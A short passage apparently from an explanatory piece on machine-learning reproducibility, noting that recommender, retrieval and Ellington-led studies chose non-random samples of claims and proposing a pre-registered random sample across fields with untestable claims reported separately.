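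None of the studies sampled from all machine-learning claims. The recommender and retrieval researchers chose fields where they already suspected a problem, while Ellington and colleagues chose tasks with public data and a clear score. A better estimate would need a random sample of claims from many fields, with the baselines, the tuning budget and the smallest difference that would count as important fixed in advance. It would also need to report separately the claims that nobody could test, instead of leaving them out.
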